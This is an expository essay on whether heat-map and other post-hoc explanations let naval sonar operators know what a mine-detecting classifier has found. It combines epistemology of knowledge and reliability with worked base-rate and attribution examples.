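# Whether post-hoc explanations let human operators know what an automated classifier has detected

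## The operator, the classifier and three things there are to know

Navies search the seabed for mines with sonar. A vehicle sends pulses of sound towards the bottom, and a computer turns the echoes into an image. A solid object appears as a bright spot, the highlight, next to a dark patch, the shadow, where the object blocked the sound. An operator reviews these images. If the navy uses automatic target recognition, a program processes them first, and the operator sees a patch of seabed with a label such as "mine, 0.93". The operator may also see a heat map, a copy of the image with colour over the parts that supposedly influenced the label most. The operator must then decide whether to send a diver.

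*Robust Sonar ATR Through Bayesian Pose Corrected Sparse Classification* (2017) divides mine hunting into a first phase of searching, classifying and mapping, and a second of relocating, identifying and neutralising the object. Divers work in the second phase. A dive takes time and involves some danger, but skipping it could lead to the loss of a ship. The heat map is supposed to help the operator decide whether to send a diver, but researchers disagree about what, if anything, an operator learns from it beyond the label.

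### What the classifier does

A classifier is a function that takes an input, here an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. People label a collection of examples, and a learning algorithm searches for a function that reproduces their labels, so nobody writes out the classifier's rule. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the steps for neural networks, the usual choice for images. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on a transformed result. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the true labels, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on the training examples. Engineers then run the finished network on a test set of images not used in training, and accept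 it if it does well.

*Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Natarajan and Nambiar, 2024) builds a sonar classifier from a collection of 2,989 images: 1,334 of fish, 753 of shipwrecks, 578 of seafloor, 167 of mines, 123 of aeroplanes and 34 of people. A network that learns from these images can only return one of those six labels, even if it is given an image of an oil drum. The label "mine" therefore means, roughly, that an image is more like the 167 pictures of mines than like the others.

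The 0.93 comes from the last step of the computation. The network produces a raw number $s_m$ for each label $m$, and a fixed formula, usually $p_m = e^{s_m}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$, turns these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Engineers often call the result a probability, which is accurate if the network is calibrated, meaning that about 93 in 100 of all images scored 0.93 really show a mine. Training does not guarantee this, and even a calibrated score holds only for a particular mix of images. Suppose the score is calibrated on a mix like Natarajan and Nambiar's, where about one image in 18 shows a mine. The odds of a mine are 1 to 17 before seeing the image, and a score of 0.93 raises them to about 13 to 1, so the image multiplies the odds by roughly 225. If the same network is used on a stretch of seabed where one object in a thousand is a mine, the same image still scores 0.93,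 but the odds are now 225 to 999, a probability of about 0.18.

That arithmetic holds only if mines and other objects look the way they did in training, and at sea they may not. Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024), in *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing*, report that the performance of recognition software on side-scan sonar degrades rapidly when the seabed is less benign. Knocton (2020), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, notes that designers typically choose high sensitivity and a liberal criterion to avoid missing targets, and accept many false alarms as a result. A "mine" label from such a system is therefore more a reason to look again than a finding.

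*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that a network's training procedure is perfectly transparent and that anyone with access can inspect the trained weights one by one. But nobody can survey them as a whole. ResNet-50, one of the networks that Natarajan and Nambiar tried, has about 25 million weights, which act together in non-linear ways. Stein and Raidl call the result prediction opacity, meaning that people do not know which real-world patterns the function encodes. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites Burrell's list of sources of opacity, which includes technical illiteracy and corporate or state secrecy as well as scale and complexity. An operator at a naval console may well face all of them at once.

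### Explanations from a second procedure

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, produced afterwards by a separate procedure. Natarajan and Nambiar, for instance, add a procedure called LIME, which alters patches of the sonar image, records how the prediction changes, and marks the patches that changed it most.

The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a model with three if-then rules that predicts from age and number of past crimes whether a person will be arrested again. A sonar counterpart might be "if the highlight is between half a metre and two metres long and the shadow is longer than the highlight, label the object a mine". Such a model needs no separate explanation because the rule that produces the label also explains it, though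 it may still be a bad rule. A heat map is produced by a second computation, which can misrepresent the network's own.

Throughout the literature, an explanation's faithfulness is distinguished from its plausibility. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They were writing about software for text, but the terms also apply to images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a more precise definition for heat maps, in which a faithful map marks all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

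Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, give an example of a heat map that is convincing but wrong. A network labelled a photograph "potted plant", and Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, coloured the plant, suggesting that the label came from the plant alone. Draelos and Carin's own method, which provably matches the calculation of the score for networks with a certain kind of final layer, showed that other parts of the photograph had contributed too. A viewer would have had no reason to doubt the Grad-CAM map, because a person would also have looked at the plant. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge by eye whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

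### The mine, the reason and the label

Take the echo with the score of 0.93 again. The operator might know that a mine is there. This is knowledge of the object, and a diver could confirm it. The operator might know which features of this image made the classifier give this label, perhaps the shape of the shadow. This is knowledge of the reason. Or the operator might know which property the classifier responds to from one image to the next, whatever its label says, and this is knowledge of what the label tracks. (What turns a true belief into knowledge is a dispute of its own, and the distinction does not depend on how it comes out.)

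Knowing why a classifier labelled one image as it did is not enough to know how it will label others. If a map highlights a shadow, the operator still cannot tell whether the shadow's length, edge or darkness mattered, and each possibility could imply a different label for the next image. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. The maps show where the evidence was in the image, but not how the network used it.

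A classifier's label can also track something quite different from what it names. *UNBOX* (2026), which presents a method for describing a classifier's labels in words from its outputs alone, reports a "daisy" label that responds to background vegetation rather than to the shape of the flower. The label will mostly be right as long as daisies appear against that kind of vegetation. A similar problem is possible with Natarajan and Nambiar's data, because all 167 of their mine images come from a single public collection and the images for the other labels come from elsewhere. A network could separate the mines by whatever is peculiar to that collection, such as its sonar or framing, and the test set would not expose this because its images come from the same sources. The data don't show that their network does this, but an operator would want it ruled out.

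An operator can know what an object is without knowing why the classifier flagged it. People judge most instruments by their record, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* applies the same standard to machine learning, arguing that users can consider a tool reliable under a specified range of conditions if it gives the right outputs consistently enough. Suppose divers have checked the last 200 objects with scores above 0.9 on a stretch of seabed and found that 197 were mines. An operator who sees another such score there has excellent grounds for believing that the object is a mine, even without a heat map or any idea whether the highlight or the shadow produced the score.

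A heat map can help in this way even if it is entirely unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the nicer-looking maps more convincing and so do better at their task, though the maps don't reflect how the model reached its output. On sonar images, the equivalent would be a neat blob over the object for correct labels and scattered speckle for incorrect ones. Such a map would be useful, but it would be odd to call it an explanation.

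Conversely, it is easy to build a case in which an operator knows why a classifier gave its label but not whether the object is there. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, deliberately puts a marker in the training images that a classifier can use as a shortcut in place of the object. This classifier outperforms a normal one when the marker is present, but its performance collapses when the marker is gone. On marked test images, a simple saliency map reveals the shortcut 96% of the time and Grad-CAM 100%. Anyone who sees those maps knows why the classifier gave its label, but doesn't thereby know that the labelled object is there, and if anything has less reason to believe it. A sonar operator would be in the same position if the heat map highlighted a timestamp in the corner of the image. The object might still be a mine, but the label would no longer be much evidence for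 it.

The map often falls on the object, but this does not show that the classifier has recognised it. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a benchmark of 3,064 brain scan images from 233 patients. Earlier work had shown that a classifier can predict the type of tumour in these images from information outside the tumour, such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. A map that overlaps the tumour may therefore miss other evidence that the classifier used. The paper's ordinary network identified pituitary tumours correctly about 95% of the time, but the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the tumour in only about 7% of cases. Either the network relied on something other than the tumour or the map misrepresented what it relied on, and these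 figures do not show which.

Testing the map separately from the classifier takes further experiments. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of heat maps in mammography, tests the map by replacing the pixels it ranks highest and checking whether the score falls further than when the lowest-ranked pixels are replaced. To test whether the classifier uses the lesion, it fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and compares the fall in the score with the fall when patches of the same shape elsewhere in the breast are filled in. An operator deciding from a label and a map can't run either test.

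### Who gets these explanations, and what for

Researchers have added heat maps and similar explanations to classifiers in several fields where a person acts on the label. Natarajan and Nambiar mention uses on radar images and in industrial settings. In radiology, *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) produces a separate map for each abnormality in a scan. In mine hunting, researchers add explanations partly because operators do not want the software. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) describes target recognition as "still hardly accepted" even where it performs almost as well as human experts. The heat maps in that trial, however, did not improve the operators' classifications.

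Some service members ask for this kind of help. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), a survey of military experts, one respondent, whose Navy community still relies on looking at raw sensor data, wanted "some overlay or feature to view". Others wanted to see a confidence level or understand the decision logic.

The largest organised effort was a programme on explainable artificial intelligence that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* gives the programme's aim as enabling users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" such systems. Appropriate trust means relying on the system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, identify the target as an end user who depends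 on the system's decisions or recommendations. Their example is a classifier that outputs "This is a cat (p = 0.93)" and a user left with questions, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" The first question asks for the system's reason and the second is close to asking what the label tracks, but the list does not include the question of whether there is a cat.

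In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, a paper from the defence contractor Raytheon, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues argue that an analyst using target recognition software needs post-hoc explanations of single outputs to verify that the target is the correct one. Verifying this requires knowledge of the object, but a heat map is at best evidence about the classifier. To draw a conclusion about the object, the analyst needs a further premise, for instance that the features on the map distinguish this kind of target from its surroundings, or that labels with similar maps have usually been right.

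## What it takes to know that the classifier is right

An operator reads the label "mine", believes it and sends a diver, who finds a mine. The operator may still not have known that the mine was there. Philosophers have collected many cases in which someone has a true belief that isn't knowledge, and some of them closely resemble reading a classifier's output.

On the traditional account of knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) states it, a person knows that something is so if and only if it is so, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. The justification condition rules out lucky guesses. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a tossed coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does.

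In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) shows how each condition can fail for a combatant who has to tell civilians from belligerents. The combatant may falsely believe that a belligerent is a civilian. The combatant may have good intelligence that someone is a civilian but not believe it, because they distrust the channel. Or the combatant may believe that someone is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is helping them. That belief may be true, but it is unjustified, because the organisation helps combatants too. A sonar operator can fail in the same ways. The lack of belief is easy to overlook. An operator who distrusts the software and dismisses a correct label does not know that a mine is there, however good the classifier is.

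It is less clear what would justify an operator in believing a label. *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019) applies the three conditions to an image classifier, treating the output "human" as a belief that the image shows a human. Engineers usually justify relying on such outputs by citing the classifier's accuracy on images held out from training. The paper objects that this average can hide the classifier's unreliability on a particular image.

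### True, justified and still lucky

In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that a belief can meet all three conditions without being knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives an example from Bertrand Russell. Someone looks at a clock that reads noon and concludes that it is noon. It is noon, and clocks are normally reliable, so the belief is true and justified. But this clock stopped twelve hours earlier. The person would have formed a false belief in the same way by looking a few minutes sooner or later, and few people would say that the person knew the time.

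Devitt's military version is closer to the operator's position. A combatant in a tank is aiming at a building that is a lawful target. A data feed that has been accurate in the past shows civilians walking in front of the building. But an adversary has intercepted the feed and is sending a false picture to make the combatant think that a shot would harm civilians. By coincidence, civilians really are walking past. The combatant's belief is true, and the feed's record justifies it, but the combatant would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty.

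A sonar classifier could produce a case like this without any enemy interference. Suppose it labels a patch of seabed "mine" because of a rock's shadow, and a mine happens to lie half buried a metre away in the same patch. The label is correct and the classifier has a good record, so the operator's belief is justified and true, but it is true only by luck. A faithful heat map would mark the shadow, and an operator who could recognise it as a rock's would see that something was wrong. This is one reason to think that knowing why the classifier chose a label matters to knowing what it has detected.

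Many philosophers tried to repair the traditional account by adding a fourth condition, such as that the belief must not rest on any false assumption. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's counterexample, a man sees a robot dog in a field that looks exactly like a real one and believes that there is a dog there, while a real dog sits out of sight a few feet away. He simply believes his eyes and infers nothing from a falsehood. In 1994 Linda Zagzebski showed how to generate such cases for any extra condition that does not itself guarantee truth. Her method starts with a false belief that meets the condition, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck.

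The recipe also works for heat maps. A false alarm could come with an entirely convincing map while a real mine happens to lie just outside the coloured area. The operator would then have a true belief that a mine is present, supported by the classifier's good record and a persuasive explanation, but still would not know it. Adding an explanation to the operator's justification cannot by itself rule out luck.

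### Judging the classifier by its record

Reliabilism is a theory of justification that owes most to Alvin Goldman. In its simplest version, given by Beddor (2026) in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs, as ordinary vision does and wishful thinking does not. The required proportion of true beliefs is vague, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), it must be well above a half and can be less than one, so a justified belief may be false. Reliabilism is externalist, meaning that what justifies a belief can lie outside anything the believer is aware of. For example, people were justified in believing what they saw long before anyone knew how eyes work.

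Computational reliabilism applies the same idea to algorithms and is the theory behind the standard that *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* uses for machine learning. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) contrasts it with attempts to justify an output by tracing how the algorithm reached it, among which he includes LIME and much other work on explanation. He holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and that evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm. He compares such an algorithm to a microscope, which people trust because its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking for, and a scientific community can accept or reject what the users report.

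Durán sorts the evidence for an algorithm's reliability into technical performance, the use of scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by the communities that use or study it. For a mine classifier, these might be its results on unfamiliar seabeds, a physical explanation of the echoes mines return, and trials by navies that did not build it.

Durán therefore argues that high accuracy is not enough to know that a classifier is right. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that they still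 had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing known about crime connects it to the shape of a face. Tracing the network's computation would not supply that connection, because it would only show how the network produced the label. In a footnote, however, he allows that a defender of post-hoc explanations could use them to argue that the network used nothing scientifically relevant.

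Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, add that reliability comes in degrees and that further information can override the reasons it provides to accept an output. They also apply the theory to a person and an AI system working together. A third party, such as a patient, is justified in accepting the joint result if the pair forms a reliable process. In mine hunting, the third party would be the diver, who needs the operator and the classifier to be reliable as a pair.

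Any such theory has to specify where and for which cases the process is reliable. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations in South Korea and Denmark often failed to match those of local clinicians. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) objects that a diagnostic system may be more reliable than doctors across the whole population but less reliable in one community or for one disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Someone who sees a maple tree through the window on a sunny afternoon is using perception, vision, and vision of a tree in good light, each with its own rate of success.

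### 95 per cent accurate, 27 per cent right

For an operator, the choice of process can make a large difference. Suppose that 2% of sonar contacts are mines, and that a classifier labels 90% of the mines "mine" but also gives that label to 5% of the other contacts. Out of 10,000 contacts, the average results would be as follows.

| | Mines | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "mine" | 180 | 490 | 670 |
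| Label "not a mine" | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The classifier is right about 180 mines and 9,310 other objects, so its accuracy is 94.9%. But only 180 of its 670 alarms are true. In symbols, with $M$ for "the object is a mine" and $A$ for "the classifier raises an alarm",

$$P(M \mid A) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.018}{0.067} \approx 0.27.$$

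The process of believing the classifier yields true beliefs about 95% of the time. The narrower process of believing it when it raises an alarm does so about 27% of the time, and that of believing it when it raises no alarm does so 99.8% of the time. An operator who has received an alarm and is deciding whether to send a diver needs the 27% figure. A reliabilist who uses that figure will conclude that the operator is not justified in believing that the object is a mine, although the alarm has raised the probability from 2% to about 27%.

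Accuracy is an especially poor guide when targets are rare. A program that labelled every contact "not a mine" without using the sonar would be right 98% of the time, more often than this classifier. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, makes the same point about a disease that 2% of patients have. Any model that rarely reports the disease will mostly be right, even if its outputs have little to do with who is ill.

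### Why a good record may not be enough

The classifier whose last 200 high scores included 197 mines does not have this problem, because its alarms are reliable. Vandenburgh argues that even this reliability can fall short of knowledge, because a belief can rest on evidence that is usually right without being properly connected to the fact it is about.

He borrows a hypothetical court case to show this. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Someone who always blamed the larger company in such cases would usually be right. But the court cannot know from this figure that a Blue Bus caused the crash, and it should not stop looking for witnesses or punish the company. Raising the company's share to 98.5%, to match the divers' record, would not obviously help, because the figure would still have nothing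 to do with this particular crash.

Unlike the bus statistic, a classifier's label depends on an image of the particular object being classified. Vandenburgh claims only that some classifiers are like the Blue Bus case. The comparison fits best when the output depends on something that merely tends to accompany the target, as with a Covid detector that relied partly on the space above patients' shoulders in X-rays.

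To say what is missing, epistemologists use conditions about what would have happened if things had been slightly different. Robert Nozick proposed one in 1981, and Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard later defended another. Applied to the operator, and leaving aside differences in wording, they are:

- **Sensitivity:** if there were no mine there, the operator, using the same method, would not believe that there was one.
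- **Safety:** in all nearby situations where the operator comes to believe by the same method that there is a mine, there is one.

(Nozick's sensitivity is not what engineers mean by the word. They use it for the detection rate, 90% in the example above.)

An operator's belief that a contact is a mine is sensitive if the operator would not hold it were there no mine, and safe if it could not easily be false when the operator holds it. The table illustrates how much these conditions can differ. If a contact is not a mine, there is a 95% chance that the classifier will raise no alarm, so an operator who believes its alarms does fairly well on sensitivity. Given an alarm, however, there is a 73% chance that the object is something else, so the operator's belief is far from safe. The comparison is rough because both conditions concern nearby possibilities, meaning the situations most similar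 to the actual one, rather than averages over all contacts. However, Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility counts as nearby when its probability, given the classifier's output, is above some threshold.

Both conditions explain the stopped clock. Devitt uses Nozick's condition, sensitivity, to explain the spoofed feed, since the combatant would have believed that civilians were there even if they had not been. Most epistemologists reject sensitivity because it has odd consequences. For example, an operator would believe that a sonar image was not a perfect forgery even if it were one, so that belief is insensitive. The operator could then know that there is a mine on the seabed without knowing that the image of it is not a perfect forgery. Safety avoids this. If nobody is in a position to forge the image, situations in which it is forged are remote, so the operator's belief is safe.

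A difficulty with the safety condition is that someone has to decide which situations are nearby. Williamson allows no false beliefs in any close situation, whereas Pritchard allows a few as long as they are not in the very closest ones. Three of the 200 high scores were false alarms. If all three came from a field of boulders and today's contact is on flat sand, they may be too remote to matter. But if nobody knows what the three had in common, nobody can say whether today's contact resembles them. The record gives the error rate, but safety also depends on where the errors occur, and knowing what the label tracks would help to establish that.

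Goldman's fake-barn case (1976), quoted in full in Davies's *Consequences of Explanationism* (2025), shows that knowledge can depend on a person's surroundings. Henry is driving through the country with his son when he sees a real barn and says, "That's a barn." He has excellent eyesight and a clear view. But the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road, and he would have taken any of them for a barn. His belief is true, and a reliable process produced it, but many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because he could so easily have been wrong.

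Vandenburgh sees the same structure when a classifier moves to a new place. His example is a Covid detector that cannot distinguish Covid from SARS. It may give knowledge where SARS is very rare, but not in a hospital with many SARS patients, even when the patient being tested has Covid. The sonar equivalent would be a classifier that cannot tell mines from oil drums. Its alarms might be safe on a clean seabed, but near an old dumping ground none would be, even those for real mines. If the same mine produced the same echo in both places, the classifier would perform the same computation on the same numbers, so the heat map would be the same too. Even a perfectly faithful map of that one output could not show the operator which situation this was. The operator would need to know that the classifier confuses mines with drums and that there are drums nearby.

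Similarly, for Vandenburgh, deliberate deception matters only if it is likely where people use the classifier. The classifier need not withstand every possible trick, since human eyesight does not either. Tricks could be likely in mine warfare, where the other side has good reason to lay decoys.

Not everyone accepts safety or the usual verdict about Henry. Davies discusses a theory on which a person knows a fact if and only if that fact explains why the person believes it. Its defenders, Tomas Bogardus and Will Perrin, reject safety and are hesitant about the barn case. Davies argues that they should say Henry knows, because the barn in front of him makes him believe that there is a barn. By the same reasoning, an operator beside the dumping ground would know about the real mine. Using the word "know" more generously in this way would not make the next alarm any more likely to be true.

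### Evidence, defeater or neither

Of the 670 alarms in the earlier example, 180 are true. Suppose the operator also gets a heat map, and that it lies on the object in 90% of true alarms and 80% of false ones. It then lies on the object for 162 mines and 392 other things, so the probability of a mine when the map lies on the object is $162/554$, or about 29%, two percentage points higher than without the map. If the map lies on the object in 90% of true alarms but only 20% of false ones, the probability is $162/260$, or about 62%.

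The general rule is that the odds of a mine after seeing the map are the odds before, here 180 to 490, multiplied by

$$r = \frac{P(\text{map on object} \mid \text{true alarm})}{P(\text{map on object} \mid \text{false alarm})}.$$

| Map on the object in | $r$ | Probability of a mine if map is on the object | Probability of a mine if map is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of true alarms, 90% of false | 1 | 27% | 27% |
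| 90% of true alarms, 80% of false | 1.1 | 29% | 16% |
| 90% of true alarms, 20% of false | 4.5 | 62% | 4% |

An explanation is therefore evidence for the label if it is more common with true alarms than with false ones. It is a defeater if it is more common with false alarms, as a map that lies away from the object is in the last two rows. It is neither if it is equally common with both, however reasonable it looks. The operator cannot tell which of the three a map is by looking at it, because that depends on how often such maps occur with true alarms and with false ones, which can be measured only by counting checked alarms.

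$r$ may often be close to 1 for maps that lie on the object. A rock also has a bright highlight and a dark shadow, and these are probably why a classifier would mistake it for a mine. The map will then lie on the rock as neatly as it would on a mine. Even the strong map in the last row leaves more than one alarm in three false, which is far from safe. To raise the probability that an alarm is true to 95%, a map that lies on the object in 90% of true alarms would have to do so in fewer than 2% of false ones.

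Some defeaters show that the label is not evidence about the object. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on reliabilism, Alice sees a red vase and believes that it is red, until a friend tells her that it is a white vase under red lights. If the friend had mentioned only the lights, Alice could no longer judge the vase's colour by how it looked, and she would have no reason to think that it was any particular colour. Likewise, if a faithful heat map marked only a timestamp, the probability of a mine would return to its initial 2%.

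Vandenburgh suggests using explanations as clues to where a classifier might fail. If a map marks a feature that should not matter, engineers can construct images that contain the feature but not the target and see whether the classifier still gives the label. If it does, its correct labels were unsafe. The engineers don't have to trust the map, because they test the classifier directly on the new images.

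The test is needed because an irrelevant feature can contribute to a classifier's computation without making its output unsafe. Vandenburgh gives a small example with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, each either 0 or 1. The model is supposed to output the value of $x$. It calculates $z = x + 0.3xy$ and outputs 1 if $z$ is greater than 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If $x$ is 0, $z$ is 0 whatever $y$ is. If $x$ is 1, $z$ is 1 when $y$ is 0 and 1.3 when $y$ is 1. The output is therefore always right.

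When both inputs are 1, however, changing $y$ to 0 would lower $z$ from 1.3 to 1, so an explanation of $z$ could reasonably name $y$ as a contributing factor. If $x$ stands for the presence of a mine and $y$ for a timestamp, a faithful heat map for $z$ would put a little colour on the timestamp. An operator who saw it might reject the classifier's output, even though the classifier never makes a mistake. An explanation of the final output, rather than of $z$, would leave $y$ out, because changing $y$ never changes the output. Vandenburgh concludes that a suspicious explanation is only defeasible evidence that something is wrong.

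### The argument against knowing by explanation

These points can be combined into an argument about what a post-hoc explanation would have to be like for an operator to learn from it what is on the seabed. An explanation gives knowledge of the object only if all of the following hold:

1. The explanation is faithful: the classifier gave the label because of the features that the explanation cites.
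2. It is informative: it narrows down how the classifier could behave on other inputs, beyond what the label alone reveals.
3. The features it cites bear on the object: they help to distinguish mines from whatever else is likely to be there.
4. The operator reads it correctly.
5. The belief that the operator ends up with could not easily be false.

Suppose a heat map marks the shadow of a contact, and the operator concludes that the object is a mine because it casts a mine's shadow. If the classifier actually relied on the texture of the sand, the operator's premise is false. If the map is faithful but compatible with almost any use of the shadow, the operator cannot tell whether the classifier would have given a rock the same label. For example, the classifier may have used the shadow's length, and rocks in the area may cast shadows just as long. The operator may also mistake the strength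 of the colour for the probability of a mine, when it represents only a share of the score. Even if none of these problems arises, there may be oil drums nearby that would have produced the same label and the same map.

Heat maps let operators know what is there only if all five conditions hold together, so a sceptic needs only one of them to fail. If one does, the operator does not know *by means of the explanation* that there is a mine, but may still know it in some other way.

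The requirement of faithfulness is the easiest to dispute, because it plays no part in calculating $r$ and even an unfaithful map can be useful. But an operator who relied only on the map's figures would be treating it as a second instrument with its own record, and a green or red light with the same figures would be just as useful. The first three conditions apply to an operator who uses the map as an explanation and infers what is on the seabed from what the classifier responded to. Operators who have the map but no figures for it can hardly use it in any other way.

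The last condition, safety, is also disputable. Those who reject it would replace it with something weaker, perhaps that the mine explains the operator's belief.

### The thermometer

An externalist will object that these requirements are far too strict. People know the temperature from reading a thermometer, though most of them could not say how it works. In 1973 David Armstrong used the thermometer as a model for knowledge itself. A good thermometer reads 98 when it is 98 degrees outside, and would read something else if the temperature were different. On theories of this kind, a belief is knowledge when it tracks the facts in the same way. Fred Dretske asked of any further justification, "Who needs it, and why?" A frog with perfectly reliable eyes gains nothing from an argument that they are reliable. An externalist would likewise see no reason why a sonar operator should need a faithful,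 informative and correctly interpreted explanation.

This is partly right. If, in the waters where a navy uses it, a classifier is as dependable as a thermometer, the operator needs only the label and not an explanation.

But few classifiers are comparable to a thermometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Armstrong's account as saying that a belief counts as knowledge if it has properties that guarantee its truth by the laws of nature. The liquid in a thermometer expands with heat in every harbour, but a classifier's rule comes from its training images, and no law of nature ensures that the rule will hold in a new harbour. Vandenburgh also points out that most scientific instruments rely on transparent and well-understood computations, and that machine learning does not. The person who reads a thermometer may not understand how it works, but other people do, and they can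 say when its reading will be wrong.

Laurence BonJour also published an older reply to externalists, in 1980. He imagined Norman, who is perfectly reliable as a clairvoyant but has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thought it plain that this belief was unjustified, because Norman had no idea where it came from. Reliabilists have several answers. Goldman once suggested that Norman's belief starts out justified but that something defeats it, and Jack Lyons argues that only certain kinds of mental system can justify beliefs without reasoning. An operator who receives a new classifier with no track record and no account of how it works is in much the same position as Norman, even if the classifier is excellent.

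Checking a classifier's record can establish its accuracy only if the check is independent of the classifier. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and she eventually concludes that the gauge is accurate. She learned about the tank only from the gauge, so the gauge would have passed her test even if it were wrong. An operator who gains confidence in a classifier because its heat maps keep highlighting the objects it labels as mines risks making the same mistake. The maps and the labels come from the same network, so the operator needs divers or some other source of information to discover that a label is wrong.

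Devitt adopts Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge, which partly supports each side. Animal knowledge is a belief that is true because of a competence, whether or not the believer can describe that competence. Reflective knowledge also requires understanding how the belief came about and how it fits with what else one knows. An experienced fighter pilot may know how to evade detection without being able to explain it. Likewise, an operator with a dependable classifier could have animal knowledge that a mine is there without being able to say why the classifier was right, or whether it would be right again beside the dumping ground. An explanation that met the five conditions would supply part of the understanding needed for reflective knowledge. Devitt would require reflective knowledge before a weapon strikes a target, but not for everyday tasks such as navigation.

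## How the explanations are computed

Whether an explanation can tell an operator why a classifier gave a label depends first on what the explanation method measures. Researchers introduced most of the common methods between 2013 and 2017, and these are still in use. In 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision* teaches two of them, gradient saliency maps and Grad-CAM. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) studies how to divide scanned pages into regions for LIME, the method Natarajan and Nambiar used on sonar images.

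A toy radar detector makes it possible to compare the methods on a case where nothing is hidden. Its image has three regions: a vehicle, the vehicle's shadow and the background, which might be a dirt track. Each region is either present (1) or blanked out (0). With $T$ for the vehicle, $S$ for the shadow and $C$ for the background, the score for the label "vehicle" is

$$f = 0.5T + 0.1S + 0.3TC.$$

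The vehicle contributes 0.5 by itself and the shadow 0.1. The background contributes nothing by itself but adds 0.3 when the vehicle is present. The score is 0.9 when all three regions are present. An operator who wants to use this detector in a forest, away from dirt tracks, would like to know how much of the 0.9 depends on the background.

### Covering part of the image

The simplest method, occlusion, covers one part of the image and records how far the score falls. The attribution of region $i$ is

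$$a_i = f(\text{whole image}) - f(\text{image with region } i \text{ covered}).$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs to find out whether a classifier was identifying the object or relying on its surroundings. One photograph showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The classifier labelled it "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible.

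In the toy example, covering the vehicle lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, covering the shadow lowers it to 0.8, and covering the background lowers it to 0.6. The attributions are therefore 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2, more than the original score. This happens because 0.3 of the score requires both the vehicle and the background to be visible. Covering either one removes that 0.3, so occlusion counts it twice.

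Occlusion can also understate a feature's importance. Suppose a mine classifier gives a score of 0.9 if it detects either a highlight or a shadow, and an image contains both. Covering the highlight doesn't change the score, because the shadow is still there, and vice versa. Both get an attribution of zero, although the score depends entirely on them.

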